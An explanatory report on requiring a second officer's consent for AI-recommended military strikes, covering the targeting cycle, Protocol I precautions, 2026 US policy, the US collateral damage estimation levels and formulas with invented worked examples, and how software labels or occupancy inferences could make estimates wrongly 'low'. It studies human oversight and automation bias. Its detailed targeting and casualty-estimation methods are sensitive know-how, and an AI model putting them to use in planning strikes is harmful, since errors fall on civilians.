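# Second-authority requirements for AI-recommended strikes: thresholds, delay and independent checks on collateral damage estimates

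## Who approves a strike and what an AI recommendation changes

A second-authority requirement is a rule that two officers, instead of one, must approve a military strike. One holds engagement authority, the power to approve that particular strike, and the other, the second authority, can stop it by refusing consent. Armed forces have long sent some strikes to a higher commander because they expected many civilian casualties. In 2026 an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, proposed a "second pair of eyes rule" for strikes that artificial intelligence (AI) recommends. A second officer would have to agree whenever such a strike met a set threshold, which could be a collateral damage category, a probability of civilian harm, or a recommendation that came from a partner country. Each unit would specify the threshold, the second officer's rank and role,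 the longest delay the check may add, and the record it leaves.

An AI-recommended strike here means an attack on a target that software nominated, ranked or assessed and that a person must still approve. The weapon does not pick the target. Several people normally handle a recommendation before it reaches the approving officer, and the software changes the work they do.

### One target, from nomination to approval

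In an invented example, intelligence analysts believe a warehouse holds attack drones. Under US joint doctrine, whose last public edition dates from 2018, the process starts before anyone knows about the warehouse, when a commander sets objectives, such as cutting the enemy's drone launches, and priorities among kinds of target. An intelligence analyst then compiles a file on the building's location, what happens inside, and who comes and goes over days or weeks (the "pattern of life"). A part of the force, such as the air command, nominates the warehouse as a target. Other intelligence staff vet the file by checking whether the evidence supports the description. Planners and lawyers validate the target by checking that a strike would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law and the rules of engagement. Staff also compare the location with a no-strike list of hospitals, schools,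 places of worship and similar sites.

Before the attack, someone has to establish positive identification, a reasonable certainty that the object of attack is a lawful military target. For a building, that mostly depends on the file and recent imagery. For a moving vehicle, it may mean an analyst watching drone video continuously.

A weaponeer, a specialist in weapon effects, then picks the munition, fuze and aimpoint. A trained analyst makes the collateral damage estimate, a forecast of harm to nearby civilians and civilian objects. If the expected harm is too high, the two of them try again with a smaller bomb or a different angle. A judge advocate, a military lawyer serving in the command, advises on the whole plan, and the commander with engagement authority approves or refuses it.

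The judge advocate is an adviser rather than a second authority, because the commander can overrule the advice and answers for the result.

The people who work on a strike after the target is identified rely on that identification rather than checking it again. The weaponeer assumes that the building is a drone store, and so does the analyst who estimates the damage to the flats next door. If the identification is wrong, the error can go unnoticed even when everyone after that point does their own job competently.

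### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

The sequence above describes deliberate targeting, in which staff work through a planned cycle (often about three days from guidance to attack in a large air campaign) and a senior commander approves a ranked list of targets. This leaves time to dispute a target. The typical danger is outdated information, because a target's file can pass every check and then sit for months while the building's use changes. The latest reporting on the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 points to outdated intelligence, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026).

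Dynamic targeting covers targets that a force finds or confirms too late for the planned cycle, such as a missile launcher that has just left its shelter. The US military breaks the work into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The force still has to identify the target, choose a weapon, estimate collateral damage and get legal advice, but it does so in minutes or hours, often in one operations room. The officer who can approve the strike is usually on shift there or reachable by phone.

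The Cove describes an illustrative case in which an Australian officer receives a strike recommendation at 02:47 from a coalition partner's software. The partner's intelligence cell, whose members the officer has never met, built the pattern of life over sixteen hours, and the screen shows a confidence of 0.94. The officer has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, and the lawyer has thirty of them to give advice. The officer asks the lawyer whether their own standard or the partner's applies, puts an improvised question to the partner's intelligence cell, and approves. The scene isn't tied to any operation or date, so it is not evidence of how long real approvals take. It does show a practical problem, which is that the officer cannot tell from "0.94" what the software compared with what, or which of the sixteen hours of work a person did.

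### The duties that the approver carries

The main legal text is Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Australia and the United Kingdom are parties. The United States never ratified it but accepts its core rules on attacks as customary law. Three of the treaty's duties matter here.

Distinction means that an attacker may target only combatants, civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. A warehouse counts as a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage" that the attacker anticipates. The treaty gives no ratio of harm to advantage that counts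 as excessive. A collateral damage estimate covers the expected harm, but a person has to assess the military advantage and weigh the two.

Article 57 adds the duty to take precautions, and it falls on everyone who plans or decides upon an attack, so the approver shares it with the staff. They must:

- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective;
- choose means and methods that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it;
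- cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive;
- warn civilians in advance where circumstances permit and the attack may affect them.

"Feasible" in Article 57 means practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military considerations. This wording suggests that a second check can be a legal duty in one case and not in another. If the target is a warehouse that will still be there tomorrow and a qualified officer is free, a commander would struggle to argue that further verification was not feasible. The argument would be much easier if the commander had only ninety seconds to decide. Article 57 does not specify how many people must check, or how.

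*The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, a May 2026 CNN report by Lyngaas, found no explicit legal limits on where AI may be used in the chain, beyond the principle that commanders answer for their decisions. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told CNN that an investigator after a bad strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence "and by extension any AI system". The Cove offers a stricter working test for the lawyer advising on the strike, which is whether the target can be distinguished as lawful on the verification held, independent of the AI. If it can't, an officer who approves the strike is relying on the software's judgment instead of their own.

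### Where the software enters

The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, a platform from the US company Palantir that takes in data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports. Just Security, citing a 2026 book by the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson, reports that US forces have used it in targeting since at least 2019, when it supported the operation that killed Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State group. In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a program of record, which gives it secure long-term funding.

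Detection, in which the software marks possible targets in imagery, is the function with the clearest public evidence. In a video that Palantir posted in March 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, showed Maven identifying potential targets and moving them into a workflow for military leaders to consider. He said that people had previously moved detections by hand between eight or nine separate systems. That was surely slow, but somebody handled each detection several times and might have noticed something odd. Nobody seems to have measured how often that happened.

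There is also decent evidence that AI is used for prioritisation. In an opinion piece for Foreign Policy In Focus, Brian Hudson describes Maven and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, as together suggesting coordinates and ranking targets in the 2026 Iran campaign. Several people familiar with US operations gave Lyngaas similar accounts, describing Claude sifting data to flag potential targets. Although a person still reads the ranked list, its order determines which targets people look at while they are fresh and which they reach at the end of a shift, if at all.

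None of these accounts shows Maven matching munitions to targets or producing the collateral damage estimate. According to a sworn Pentagon declaration of June 2026, quoted by Just Security, a government version of xAI's chatbot Grok contributed to Maven workflows behind the use of more than 2,000 munitions on 2,000 targets in 96 hours. That places the software close to weapon choice but does not establish what it did there. Members of Congress seem to think AI could have a role in that choice, because the House defence bill discussed below covers AI used in weaponeering. For now, claims that "the AI does the collateral damage estimate" in US operations go beyond the public record.

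Accuracy figures are scarce and old. In early tests Maven identified tanks correctly 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts, and its score fell to 30 per cent in snow. These figures are weak evidence about the software that US forces used in 2026. They also don't distinguish between missing tanks and mistaking other vehicles for tanks. A program could score 60 per cent by overlooking four tanks in ten or by labelling four lorries in ten as tanks, and the second error could expose people near the lorries to a strike.

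Some targeting specialists expect software to reduce errors at this stage. One suggestion, which Bloomberg reported in June 2026, is to automatically compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps and alert a person when a supposed barracks appears there as something else. This check would be an alternative to a second officer's review, and it might be faster and cheaper.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

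Maven is a decision support system, meaning software that gives recommendations or estimates to a person who decides. An autonomous weapon, once someone activates it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Blanchard and Bruun's 2025 study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, places both in a four-phase cycle: setting goals, developing targets and choosing means, executing the mission, and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons operate only in the execution phase. Decision support can be used in several phases, and it can describe (flag a vehicle), predict (forecast where a unit will move) or prescribe (recommend an attack).

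An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a bus may attack it, but the same mistake by a decision support system leads to a strike only if a person acts on it. A second-authority requirement makes sense only for decision support, because only there does a human decide whether to strike after the system has identified a target, and a second person can be added to that decision.

Blanchard and Bruun also warn that, in practice, someone who relies too heavily on the software can become a "passive approver of system recommendations". A human still formally makes the decision, but in effect the software chooses and the officer's approval only adds a few seconds.

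### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on a machine. Psychologists split it into two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine's wrong advice even though other available information contradicts it. In an error of omission, a person fails to notice or act on a problem because the machine did not flag it.

Suppose the software labels the warehouse a drone store, but a recent photograph in the file shows bakery vans at the loading dock. An officer who reads the label, skims past the photograph and approves the strike makes an error of commission. Now suppose the warehouse is a drone store, but a clinic opened across the road last month and the software has no record of it. An officer who takes the absence of a warning to mean there is nothing to warn about, and approves the strike, makes an error of omission.

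Omissions seem harder to fix with a second signature than wrong labels. A sceptical colleague can question a wrong label on the screen, but nothing prompts anyone to look for a clinic that the screen does not show. A second officer with the same screen is no better placed than the first to notice that the clinic is missing.

Writers on military AI most often cite Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying people as suspected militants in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, drawing on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that personnel sometimes approved its recommendations after about twenty seconds. The Israeli military rejects the published figures as baseless and calls Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. Even if the twenty-second figure is right, it does not by itself demonstrate automation bias, because officers may approve quickly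 on orders from their superiors rather than because they trust the machine too much. A second approver might help with misplaced trust, but if the haste comes from orders, the second approver will be under the same orders.

### US policy in 2026

The main American text is Directive 3000.09, a policy on autonomy in weapon systems that the Pentagon reissued in January 2023. Lyngaas reported in May 2026 that it was still in effect. The directive requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it leaves "appropriate" open to interpretation.

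That phrase applies to weapons, and mainly to how engineers design and test them, though people sometimes quote it as though it governed every military use of AI. A program that ranks buildings for a human reader is not a weapon. For such a program, the Pentagon relies on the general principle of command responsibility. An official told CNN that responsibility for lawful use rests with the human operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". This establishes who is to blame but gives the operator no procedure for testing a recommendation.

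The second text is the joint targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon revised in April 2026 without announcing it. The document is unclassified but not public, so outsiders depend on Bloomberg's account, published in The Straits Times as *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating each action, and looks ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The difference matters for any second-authority rule because a second officer can stop a strike that a person initiates by withholding consent, but would have to object in time to stop one that AI initiates.

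Under the same doctrine, the military should avoid relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and commanders remain responsible for compliance with the law of war. According to Bloomberg, the doctrine also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them.

Those might have followed from the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June 2026 (the date given in a legal summary on Mondaq). It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. A search of news coverage from mid-August onward found no report of a new directive, but this is weak evidence because the department had revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it a few months earlier.

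Section 1524 of the House defence policy bill for fiscal year 2027 addresses recommendation software more directly. It would make the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to AI systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions on the use of force. Hudson's summary of the committee's bill lists operational planning, target development, weaponeering and engagement recommendations. A natural reading would include programs that estimate collateral damage. The updated policy would have to cover human responsibility, audit trails, testing, training and human intervention, and sort AI systems into categories, each with its own constraints.

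The clause is not yet final. The House passed its bill on 22 July 2026, by 216 votes to 212 according to Lee's *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Time, 2026), or 219 to 206 according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. A vote to open debate on the Senate's version had failed eight days earlier. As of 17 November, Congress still had to negotiate and pass a joint text, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

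The Senate's version goes further in one respect. Its section 1647 would have the Pentagon sort autonomous weapons and military AI used in targeting into two tiers of risk, each with a required level of human judgment. A second officer's consent would fit in the upper tier, but Just Security's description of the section mentions no such requirement.

### Whether any rule already requires a second officer

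None of the published rules and bills described here requires a second officer because a recommendation came from AI. An article in The Cove quotes Britain's wording as "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's as "appropriate levels of judgment and care", neither of which specifies how many people must be involved. According to the same article, published Australian doctrine sets no standard for a commander who receives an AI-derived recommendation.

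Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, one of several Senate bills from May and June 2026, comes closest. It would send uncertain or anomalous AI outputs for additional human review. The trigger is the system's uncertainty, not the number of people the strike might kill, so a system that is confidently wrong about the warehouse would not prompt a review. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would instead name one commander as accountable for each engagement or class of engagements. This is compatible with giving someone else a veto, but the bill focuses on making one person answerable, and it is not obvious that an answerable person checks any better. At a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026, witnesses doubted that human approval is enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control, as Oliverio (2026) reported for Military Times in *AI military targeting may move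 faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

A command somewhere may well require two signatures on any strike its software proposes without the rule being public. Armed forces keep most rules of engagement and operations-room procedures secret, and the 2026 US targeting doctrine is not publicly available.

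## How a collateral damage estimate is made and where it can be wrong

A collateral damage category is one possible trigger for requiring a second officer's consent. "CDE 3 Low" beside a target means only that no civilian building or gathering the analyst knows about lies within a set distance of the target. An officer could easily misread it as meaning that the strike is unlikely to hurt civilians.

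The US method is the best documented. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, issue it as an instruction numbered CJCSI 3160.01. The 2009 version, *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology*, and a 2015 revision under the same title are public. The version in force is CJCSI 3160.01E of 31 July 2024, but a search found no public text of it. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) cites the 2024 version and still has one lesson for each of the five levels in the older texts, so the structure has probably survived, though the numerical limits may have changed.

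### Five questions and five levels

Under the 2015 instruction, commanders and their staff must answer five questions before engaging any target:

1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected buildings or serious environmental hazards within reach of the weapon's effects?
3. Could a different weapon, or a different way of using it, spare them and still accomplish the mission?
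4. If not, how many civilian casualties would the attack probably cause?
5. Would the harm be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and must a higher commander decide?

The estimate stops if the target has not been positively identified. If it has, the analyst assesses the likely collateral damage in five stages, called CDE levels, and the commander then judges whether that harm would be excessive.

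Each level gives a result of "low" or "high". At Levels 1 to 4, "low" generally means that no known civilian object lies inside a hazard area around the target. The estimate then ends, and the force may attack under that level's restrictions. If the result is "high", the analyst moves up a level, where the hazard area is usually smaller but there are fewer weapons, or fewer ways to use them, to choose from.

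| Level | What the analyst works with | What a "low" result permits |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial analysis | One radius that covers almost every conventional US weapon | Almost any conventional weapon |
| 2. General analysis | The largest radius among guided weapons of a given type | Guided weapons only |
| 3. Weaponeering analysis | The radius of a particular warhead and fuze | That warhead, or one with a smaller radius |
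| 4. Refined analysis | A warhead that explodes inside the target or underground, and the construction of nearby buildings | That warhead, normally with a delayed fuze |
| 5. Casualty analysis | An estimated number of civilian casualties | The weapon analysed, sometimes only by day or only by night |

Unguided bombs and artillery skip Level 2. Some targets go to Level 5 no matter how far away the neighbours are, including any "dual-use" facility, meaning one that serves both military and civilian purposes or has civilian staff.

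A bomb that must bury itself before it explodes may do less damage to the target, and an aircraft that must attack from one direction may have to fly past air defences. Planners therefore have a reason to want a "low" estimate at an early level, which avoids these restrictions and also saves time.

### The hazard area and total error

The collateral effects radius is the distance beyond which the risk to civilians falls below that level's limit. A technical group publishes these radii in tables. The analyst measures the radius from the aimpoint, or from the outline of the whole target, and the ground inside it is the collateral hazard area.

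The radius has to allow for how far the warhead's effects reach and for how far from the intended point it may land. The second allowance is called total error, and it has two components. Delivery error is the radius of the circle around the aimpoint in which 90 per cent of the munitions should land. Target location error is the distance from the recorded coordinates within which the target's true position lies 90 per cent of the time. Total error is the root sum square of the two:

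total error = √(delivery error² + target location error²)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the delivery error is 6 metres and the target location error is 8 metres. Total error is √(36 + 64), or 10 metres. Simply adding them would give 14 metres, but that would treat both errors as large and in the same direction every time. If the warhead's effects reach 50 metres, and the table adds the total error to that, the collateral effects radius is 60 metres. (The 2015 text describes the tables as combining the two without giving the formula.)

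The warehouse in the earlier example has flats next to it. If the flats are 70 metres from the aimpoint, they lie outside the 60-metre radius, and the estimate ends at Level 3 Low if nothing else is nearby. At 55 metres they would lie inside the radius, and the analyst would have to consider a delayed fuze, a smaller bomb or the next level.

The compilers build some caution into the tables. For guided weapons at Level 3, they base the radius on the least accurate guidance system that can carry the warhead, and they round the values up. The allowance should cover most ordinary misses by a working weapon.

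Target location error measures how precisely the force knows where something is, so it can't cover a mistake about what the building is. If analysts have located a supposed warehouse to within two metres and it is really a bakery, the error in the formula is still two metres.

### What the limits mean

At Levels 1 to 3, the limit is a less than 10 per cent chance of a serious wound to an unprotected person standing on open, rolling ground in a summer-weight uniform. The 2009 text refers to "serious/lethal wounds". Warhead fragments are usually the main danger.

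Level 4 has a different limit because the warhead explodes underground or inside the target, where most fragments should be absorbed, and the main concern is that nearby buildings will collapse on the people inside them. The limit is less than 1 per cent "fractional structural damage" from blast, meaning the share of a building that the blast damages. Elsewhere, though, the Joint Chiefs of Staff write of a less than 1 per cent *probability* of fractional structural damage, which is a different quantity, and the released text doesn't reconcile the two.

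Neither limit is the probability that a strike harms a civilian, which also depends on how many people are nearby. The 10 per cent limit applies to one person at the edge of the hazard area. Suppose 20 people stand just outside that edge and each faces a 9 per cent risk of a serious wound. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.91²⁰, or about 85 per cent. If nobody is there, the chance is zero, but the same warhead could get a Level 3 Low in both cases.

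The 85 per cent figure is probably too high for a real strike, because the radius already includes an allowance for a miss and most munitions land closer to the aimpoint than that allowance. The example shows only that nobody can convert a CDE level into a probability of civilian harm without knowing who is nearby. A person in the hazard area whom the analyst doesn't know about could face a risk far higher than 10 per cent.

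### Counting people at Level 5

Levels 1 to 4 don't produce a casualty figure. At Level 5 the analyst fills in a worksheet with a line for each civilian building or outdoor site that the hazard area touches. The calculation for each line is:

casualty estimate = (affected area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The analyst multiplies a building's length, width and number of floors to get its total floor area, then works out how much of that is affected using the share of the building inside the hazard area, to the nearest 5 per cent. The analyst takes the number of people from a table for the country or region, which has separate values for day, night and special events such as religious holidays. The released table has rows for homes, schools, hospitals, shops and other uses, but its cells are blank.

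The casualty factor is 1.0 for outdoor sites and for buildings that reach into the inner half of the radius. It is 0.25 for buildings that only the outer half touches, so the estimate counts a quarter of the people in the affected part as casualties. For dual-use targets, the factor is always 1.0.

Suppose the planners now need a larger bomb for the warehouse, and the flats fall inside the outer half of the hazard area even at Level 4. The block is 80 feet long, 50 feet wide and three floors high, so its total floor area is 12,000 square feet. The hazard area covers 40 per cent of that, or 4,800 square feet. With an invented night-time density of 5 people per 1,000 square feet, the estimate is 4.8 × 5 × 0.25, or 6 casualties. With a daytime density of 3, the estimate is 3.6, which the analyst rounds up to 4.

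The analyst compares these totals with the non-combatant casualty cut-off value (NCV), the expected number of civilian casualties above which a higher authority must decide. If the cut-off value is 4, only the night figure exceeds it. The result is Level 5 Low with the restriction "day attack only", even though the estimate predicts four civilian casualties. "Low" here means within the limit set for the operation, so a higher limit would turn some "high" results into "low" ones without reducing the expected casualties.

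The worksheet omits people inside a purely military target unless intelligence shows that the enemy is using civilians there as human shields. That makes sense if the building is military, but if a bakery has been misidentified as a military warehouse, the estimate leaves out its workers.

The instruction warns against presenting a Level 5 result as a precise casualty count, because there is no precise way to predict who will be present. It also says staff should not use the method as the sole reason to delay an attack on a lawful target. Similarly, *Estimation des dommages collatéraux* (2014), from the French forces' joint doctrine centre (CICDE), describes its method as a decision-support tool rather than a restrictive framework.

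### What the method leaves out

The released instructions list several things that an estimate does not cover:

- passers-by, such as pedestrians and people in cars, whose presence the analyst cannot predict with reasonable certainty;
- weapons that malfunction, unknown delivery errors, and changes that the crew make to the planned delivery;
- explosions that the strike sets off in stored ammunition or fuel, an exclusion that appears in the 2015 list but not in that of 2009;
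- tank guns, heavy machine guns, small aircraft rockets and most aircraft guns, which don't require a formal estimate.

If the warehouse contains armed drones, the stored explosives could do more damage to the flats than the bomb. The analyst can warn the commander about this but has no standard way to add it to the casualty figure. Blast also throws debris from buildings. The Joint Chiefs recognise this debris as a significant danger to civilians, but in 2015 nobody had measured its effects well enough to include them in the estimate.

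On 17 March 2017, a US aircraft bombed a building in west Mosul to kill two snipers on its second floor. According to Defense Daily, a US trade publication, the bomb set off explosives that the Islamic State group had planted, and more than 100 civilians died. Staff had not made even an informal estimate just before the strike, because the snipers threatened Iraqi troops within 65 metres and earlier pattern-of-life work suggested that civilians were unlikely to be inside. The investigating officer concluded that the general who approved the strike didn't know about the civilians and would have refused if he had. A formal estimate might not have helped, because an analyst who held the same belief about who was inside and made no allowance for the explosives could have followed the method correctly and still predicted few or no casualties.

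Misidentification is probably a bigger problem than any of these exclusions. Both the 2009 instruction and its successor contain a note that, according to operational feedback, most collateral damage incidents result from target misidentification. The note gives no figures and doesn't define an incident, so it is better read as the judgment of experienced staff than as a research finding. If the note is right, most of the harm begins with a mistaken identification that the estimate treats as correct. In 2015 the Joint Chiefs reworded the first of the five questions to make clear that the analyst confirms that someone has positively identified the target, but is not primarily responsible for identifying it.

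The rule on old imagery also became looser. In 2009 an analyst could use images up to 90 days old, or up to 180 days old if nothing suggested that the area had changed. From 2015 an analyst with no images from the past 90 days could still produce an estimate, but had to tell the commander about the added risk. Even under the stricter rule, an analyst could use a 60-day-old image that would not show a clinic that had opened near the target a month earlier.

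### Who makes the estimate

US analysts qualify through an accredited course. The 2026 version lasts five days, or about 40 hours including preparatory reading, with 18.5 hours of lectures and roughly 12 of practical exercises. Students must score at least 80 per cent on both a practical and a written exam, and anyone who fails either must retake the whole course. Schools in Canada, France, Australia and the Netherlands also teach it, as does a NATO centre in Britain, so officers from different countries may well share a method and its blind spots.

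The course's introduction to automated estimation lasts an hour, comes after the exams and is not tested. The Joint Targeting School attributes this to software limitations at individual schools. Under the 2015 rules, each graduate still had to show proficiency with the local software and make accurate estimates under a certified analyst's supervision. Analysts who went 12 months without making an estimate had to recertify. It is not public how hard the local tests are or whether they include deliberately wrong inputs.

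Dynamic targeting often has to proceed without the full process. A forward observer, an air controller or the aircrew can instead make a "field CDE", typically a spoken judgment based on the same concepts and tables. It typically excludes Level 4 analysis, and the Joint Chiefs call it a degraded mode that can increase risk. Commanders who authorise one should ensure that the approval chain includes a certified analyst. An AI recommendation that leaves ninety seconds for a decision may therefore come with a weaker estimate than a recommendation for a planned strike.

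### Whether the estimates match the harm

To test the method properly, researchers would compare analysts' predictions with the outcomes of many strikes. For Level 5 strikes, they could compare the casualty estimates with the casualties that investigators later found. Analysts don't estimate casualties at earlier levels, so researchers would instead measure how often strikes rated "low" harmed civilians, and how far those civilians were from the impact.

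No comparison of these estimates with actual casualties appears to be public. *Civilian Casualties: We Need Better Estimates—Not Just Better Numbers*, a 2018 study co-written by Larry Lewis of the research organisation CNA, found that the formal process "has never been calibrated with real world data". A 2010 study for the Joint Staff had already called for such validation. In comments to Defense Daily around January 2021, Lewis described a systematic problem of strikes on buildings causing casualties that nobody had anticipated during approval. He blamed the lack of follow-up on a shortage of resources and on having no one to champion the work.

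The Pentagon says in another Defense Daily article that the process is rigorous and that it routinely updates the method using analysis of weapons and strikes. That may be true and still not answer the criticism, because warhead tests can show that a radius is too short but not how often analysts mistake an occupied building for an empty one.

The 2018 study acknowledged that the method could overestimate or underestimate harm. If it overestimates harm in some situations, commanders are turning down or delaying strikes that would have been safe. Until someone makes the comparison, it's hard to know how often a "low" estimate is wrong, and harder still to know whether AI inputs would make the estimates better or worse.

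### Inputs that AI could supply

Analysts already use software for the measurements and arithmetic. In 2019 a US Air Force document described one program, the Digital Precision Strike Suite Collateral Damage Estimation tool, as mandatory for estimates of weapon damage. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, told Defense Daily that tools of this kind "require direct input from trained analysts". The public record doesn't show AI supplying that input in US operations, but it could do so at several points in the method.

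Software could use images and intelligence records to label a building's function, such as home, shop or storage building. That label affects whether the analyst treats the target as dual-use and which row of the population table applies to neighbouring buildings. Under the 2015 instruction, a trained imagery analyst decides whether a building is habitable and what it's for, "if time permits". When there isn't time, a software label already on the screen would be an obvious substitute.

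A mistaken label can change the result even when every later calculation is correct. If software labels the flats beside the warehouse as offices, the night-time density might fall from 5 people per 1,000 square feet to 0.2 (both figures are invented). The night estimate then drops from 6 casualties to 0.24, which rounds up to 1. Because this is below the cut-off value of 4, the "day attack only" restriction no longer applies, and the force may bomb at night, when the residents are home.

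Software could also estimate occupancy more directly. The method lets analysts replace the standard density, a crude regional average, with a figure from current intelligence, including the pattern of life, which could be more accurate if the data are good. For example, AI analysis of two weeks of surveillance might show that a supposed office has lights on and children at the door every evening. The substituted figure is valid only while the force maintains positive identification and keeps the pattern-of-life data current, which is hard to check in the middle of the night.

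Phone data is one possible source. Suppose a mast near the warehouse normally connects to 500 phones at night and now connects to 200. Software might infer that 60 per cent of the residents have left, and cut the estimate for a block of 60 people to 24. The night casualty estimate becomes 2.4, rounded up to 3, which is rated "low". But the missing phones may have flat batteries, the network may be failing, and young children may never have had phones. A mast also covers many buildings, and people who stay in a war zone aren't spread evenly among them. If relatives from elsewhere have moved in and the block now holds 90 people, the same formula gives 9 casualties.

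Yuval Abraham's sources described a similar shortcut in Gaza. They said that software took the number of people who had lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood believed to have left, and that officers did not watch the house to check. The Israeli military disputes his reporting. In the sources' account, as in the phone example, an average for a district became a figure for a single building, with no indication of how uncertain it was.

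The estimate also depends on location data. The 2015 instruction warns that automated tools need accurate plots of protected sites, and that coordinates from imagery with 5-metre or 10-metre resolution are not accurate enough. A site missing from the data can distort the estimate more than one plotted in the wrong place.

Suppose the clinic is 55 metres from the aimpoint and the flats are 70 metres away. At Levels 1 and 2, the hazard area is so large that the flats alone make the result "high". At Level 3, the radius shrinks to 60 metres. The software has no record of the clinic, so it treats the flats as the nearest civilian building, and the estimate ends in "low". It never reaches Level 5, where someone might have asked who is nearby at different times of day. If the analyst had known about the clinic, the result with that fuze would have been "high". A delayed fuze might have cut the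 radius to 45 metres, allowing the force to strike the warehouse with less danger to the patients.

An estimate ends once the result is "low", so a missed civilian site is hard to catch. If the software reports a school that doesn't exist, an analyst takes a closer look because the result is "high", but the work stops if the software misses a clinic. False alarms therefore get more scrutiny than omissions, although omissions are the errors that expose people to a strike. A second officer would need a newer photograph, a current list of medical sites, or someone who knows the street to find the clinic.

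## What makes a second authority an independent check

An officer who knows about a clinic across the road from a target warehouse can protect the patients only by getting the strike stopped or changed. A second authority can do that, because the commander with engagement authority can't overrule a refusal. But a second authority could have this power and still know nothing that the commander doesn't. To be an independent check, it must also be likely to catch errors that the commander missed.

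### Arrangements that resemble a second authority

Armed forces already involve more than one person in most strikes, usually through legal advice. British doctrine also provides for a policy adviser. According to War on the Rocks, a US defence publication, the lawyer considers whether the force could lawfully strike the target, and the policy adviser considers whether it should. The two may well notice different problems, but the commander makes the decision. If a commander never goes against the lawyer, the lawyer has something close to a veto, though a new commander may not defer in the same way.

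Escalation sends a strike to a higher commander, for example because the expected casualties exceed the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. The higher commander decides instead of the lower one, so one person's consent is still enough. Escalation comes closer to dual approval if the lower commander must support the request before it goes up, because either commander can then stop the strike. That only helps if the lower commander assesses the target and doesn't just forward the file because the casualty estimate is above the cut-off.

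A second signature on the same file meets the definition if the signer may refuse. This is the easiest way to comply with a second-authority rule, and a busy headquarters would probably come to rely on it, even though the signer sees only what the commander saw.

A review after a strike can be much more thorough than a check before it, because investigators may have weeks and can interview survivors. The review may prevent later mistakes, but it comes too late to protect the people harmed in that strike.

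### The two-person rule for nuclear weapons

The best-known requirement for two people is the US two-person rule for nuclear weapons. Whenever anyone has access to a weapon or certain components, at least two authorised people must be present, each able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised procedure. Missile crews also need two officers to turn their launch keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both.

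These precautions guard mainly against one person who is disloyal, unwell or careless. The crew check that a launch order is authentic, but they don't judge whether the target is the right one and don't have the information to do so. The rule also doesn't cover the decision to launch, because the US president can order a launch without anyone else's consent.

The usual worry with an AI-recommended strike is that an authorized officer will approve it by honest mistake. The nuclear model is a poor guide to preventing that. It has two crew members check an order against the same codes, which works because the codes are correct and the crew only need to confirm that the order matches. If two officers check a strike against the same file, they will agree even if the file is wrong.

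### The five parts of independence

A second officer can be more or less independent in each of five respects: information, tools, order of review, incentives and the power to stop the strike.

The second officer needs evidence from outside the commander's file, or at least the raw material behind that file. Sari (2026) explains in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that target selection in NATO doctrine gradually narrows a pool of candidates. An officer who sees only the last candidate can't tell what the software discarded, or why. Marijan argues in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* that the system's design, its data and the expected pace may already have influenced the judgment by the time a person formally authorises a strike.

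New imagery helps less if the second officer opens it in the same program the commander used, which may put the same wrong label on the flats. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, a Pentagon office that Congress requires, has developed a layer of civilian data for the Maven Smart System, according to the Pentagon's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026). The layer could be a real improvement for staff who had no civilian data before. But if the commander and the second officer both rely on it, a clinic missing from the layer is missing for both. A plain image viewer and a separately maintained list of hospitals would be cruder but more independent.

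The second officer should write down a judgment before seeing the machine's answer or the commander's. People who see a number first tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. An officer who already knows that the estimate is "Level 3 Low" will probably look for reasons to accept it.

**Incentives.** The second officer's independence depends partly on who writes their performance report and what the command counts as success. If the commander writes the report and the headquarters counts targets struck per day, the officer usually risks more by refusing a strike than by consenting to it. Conversely, an officer whom superiors blame for every civilian death but never for a missed target has good reason to refuse almost everything.

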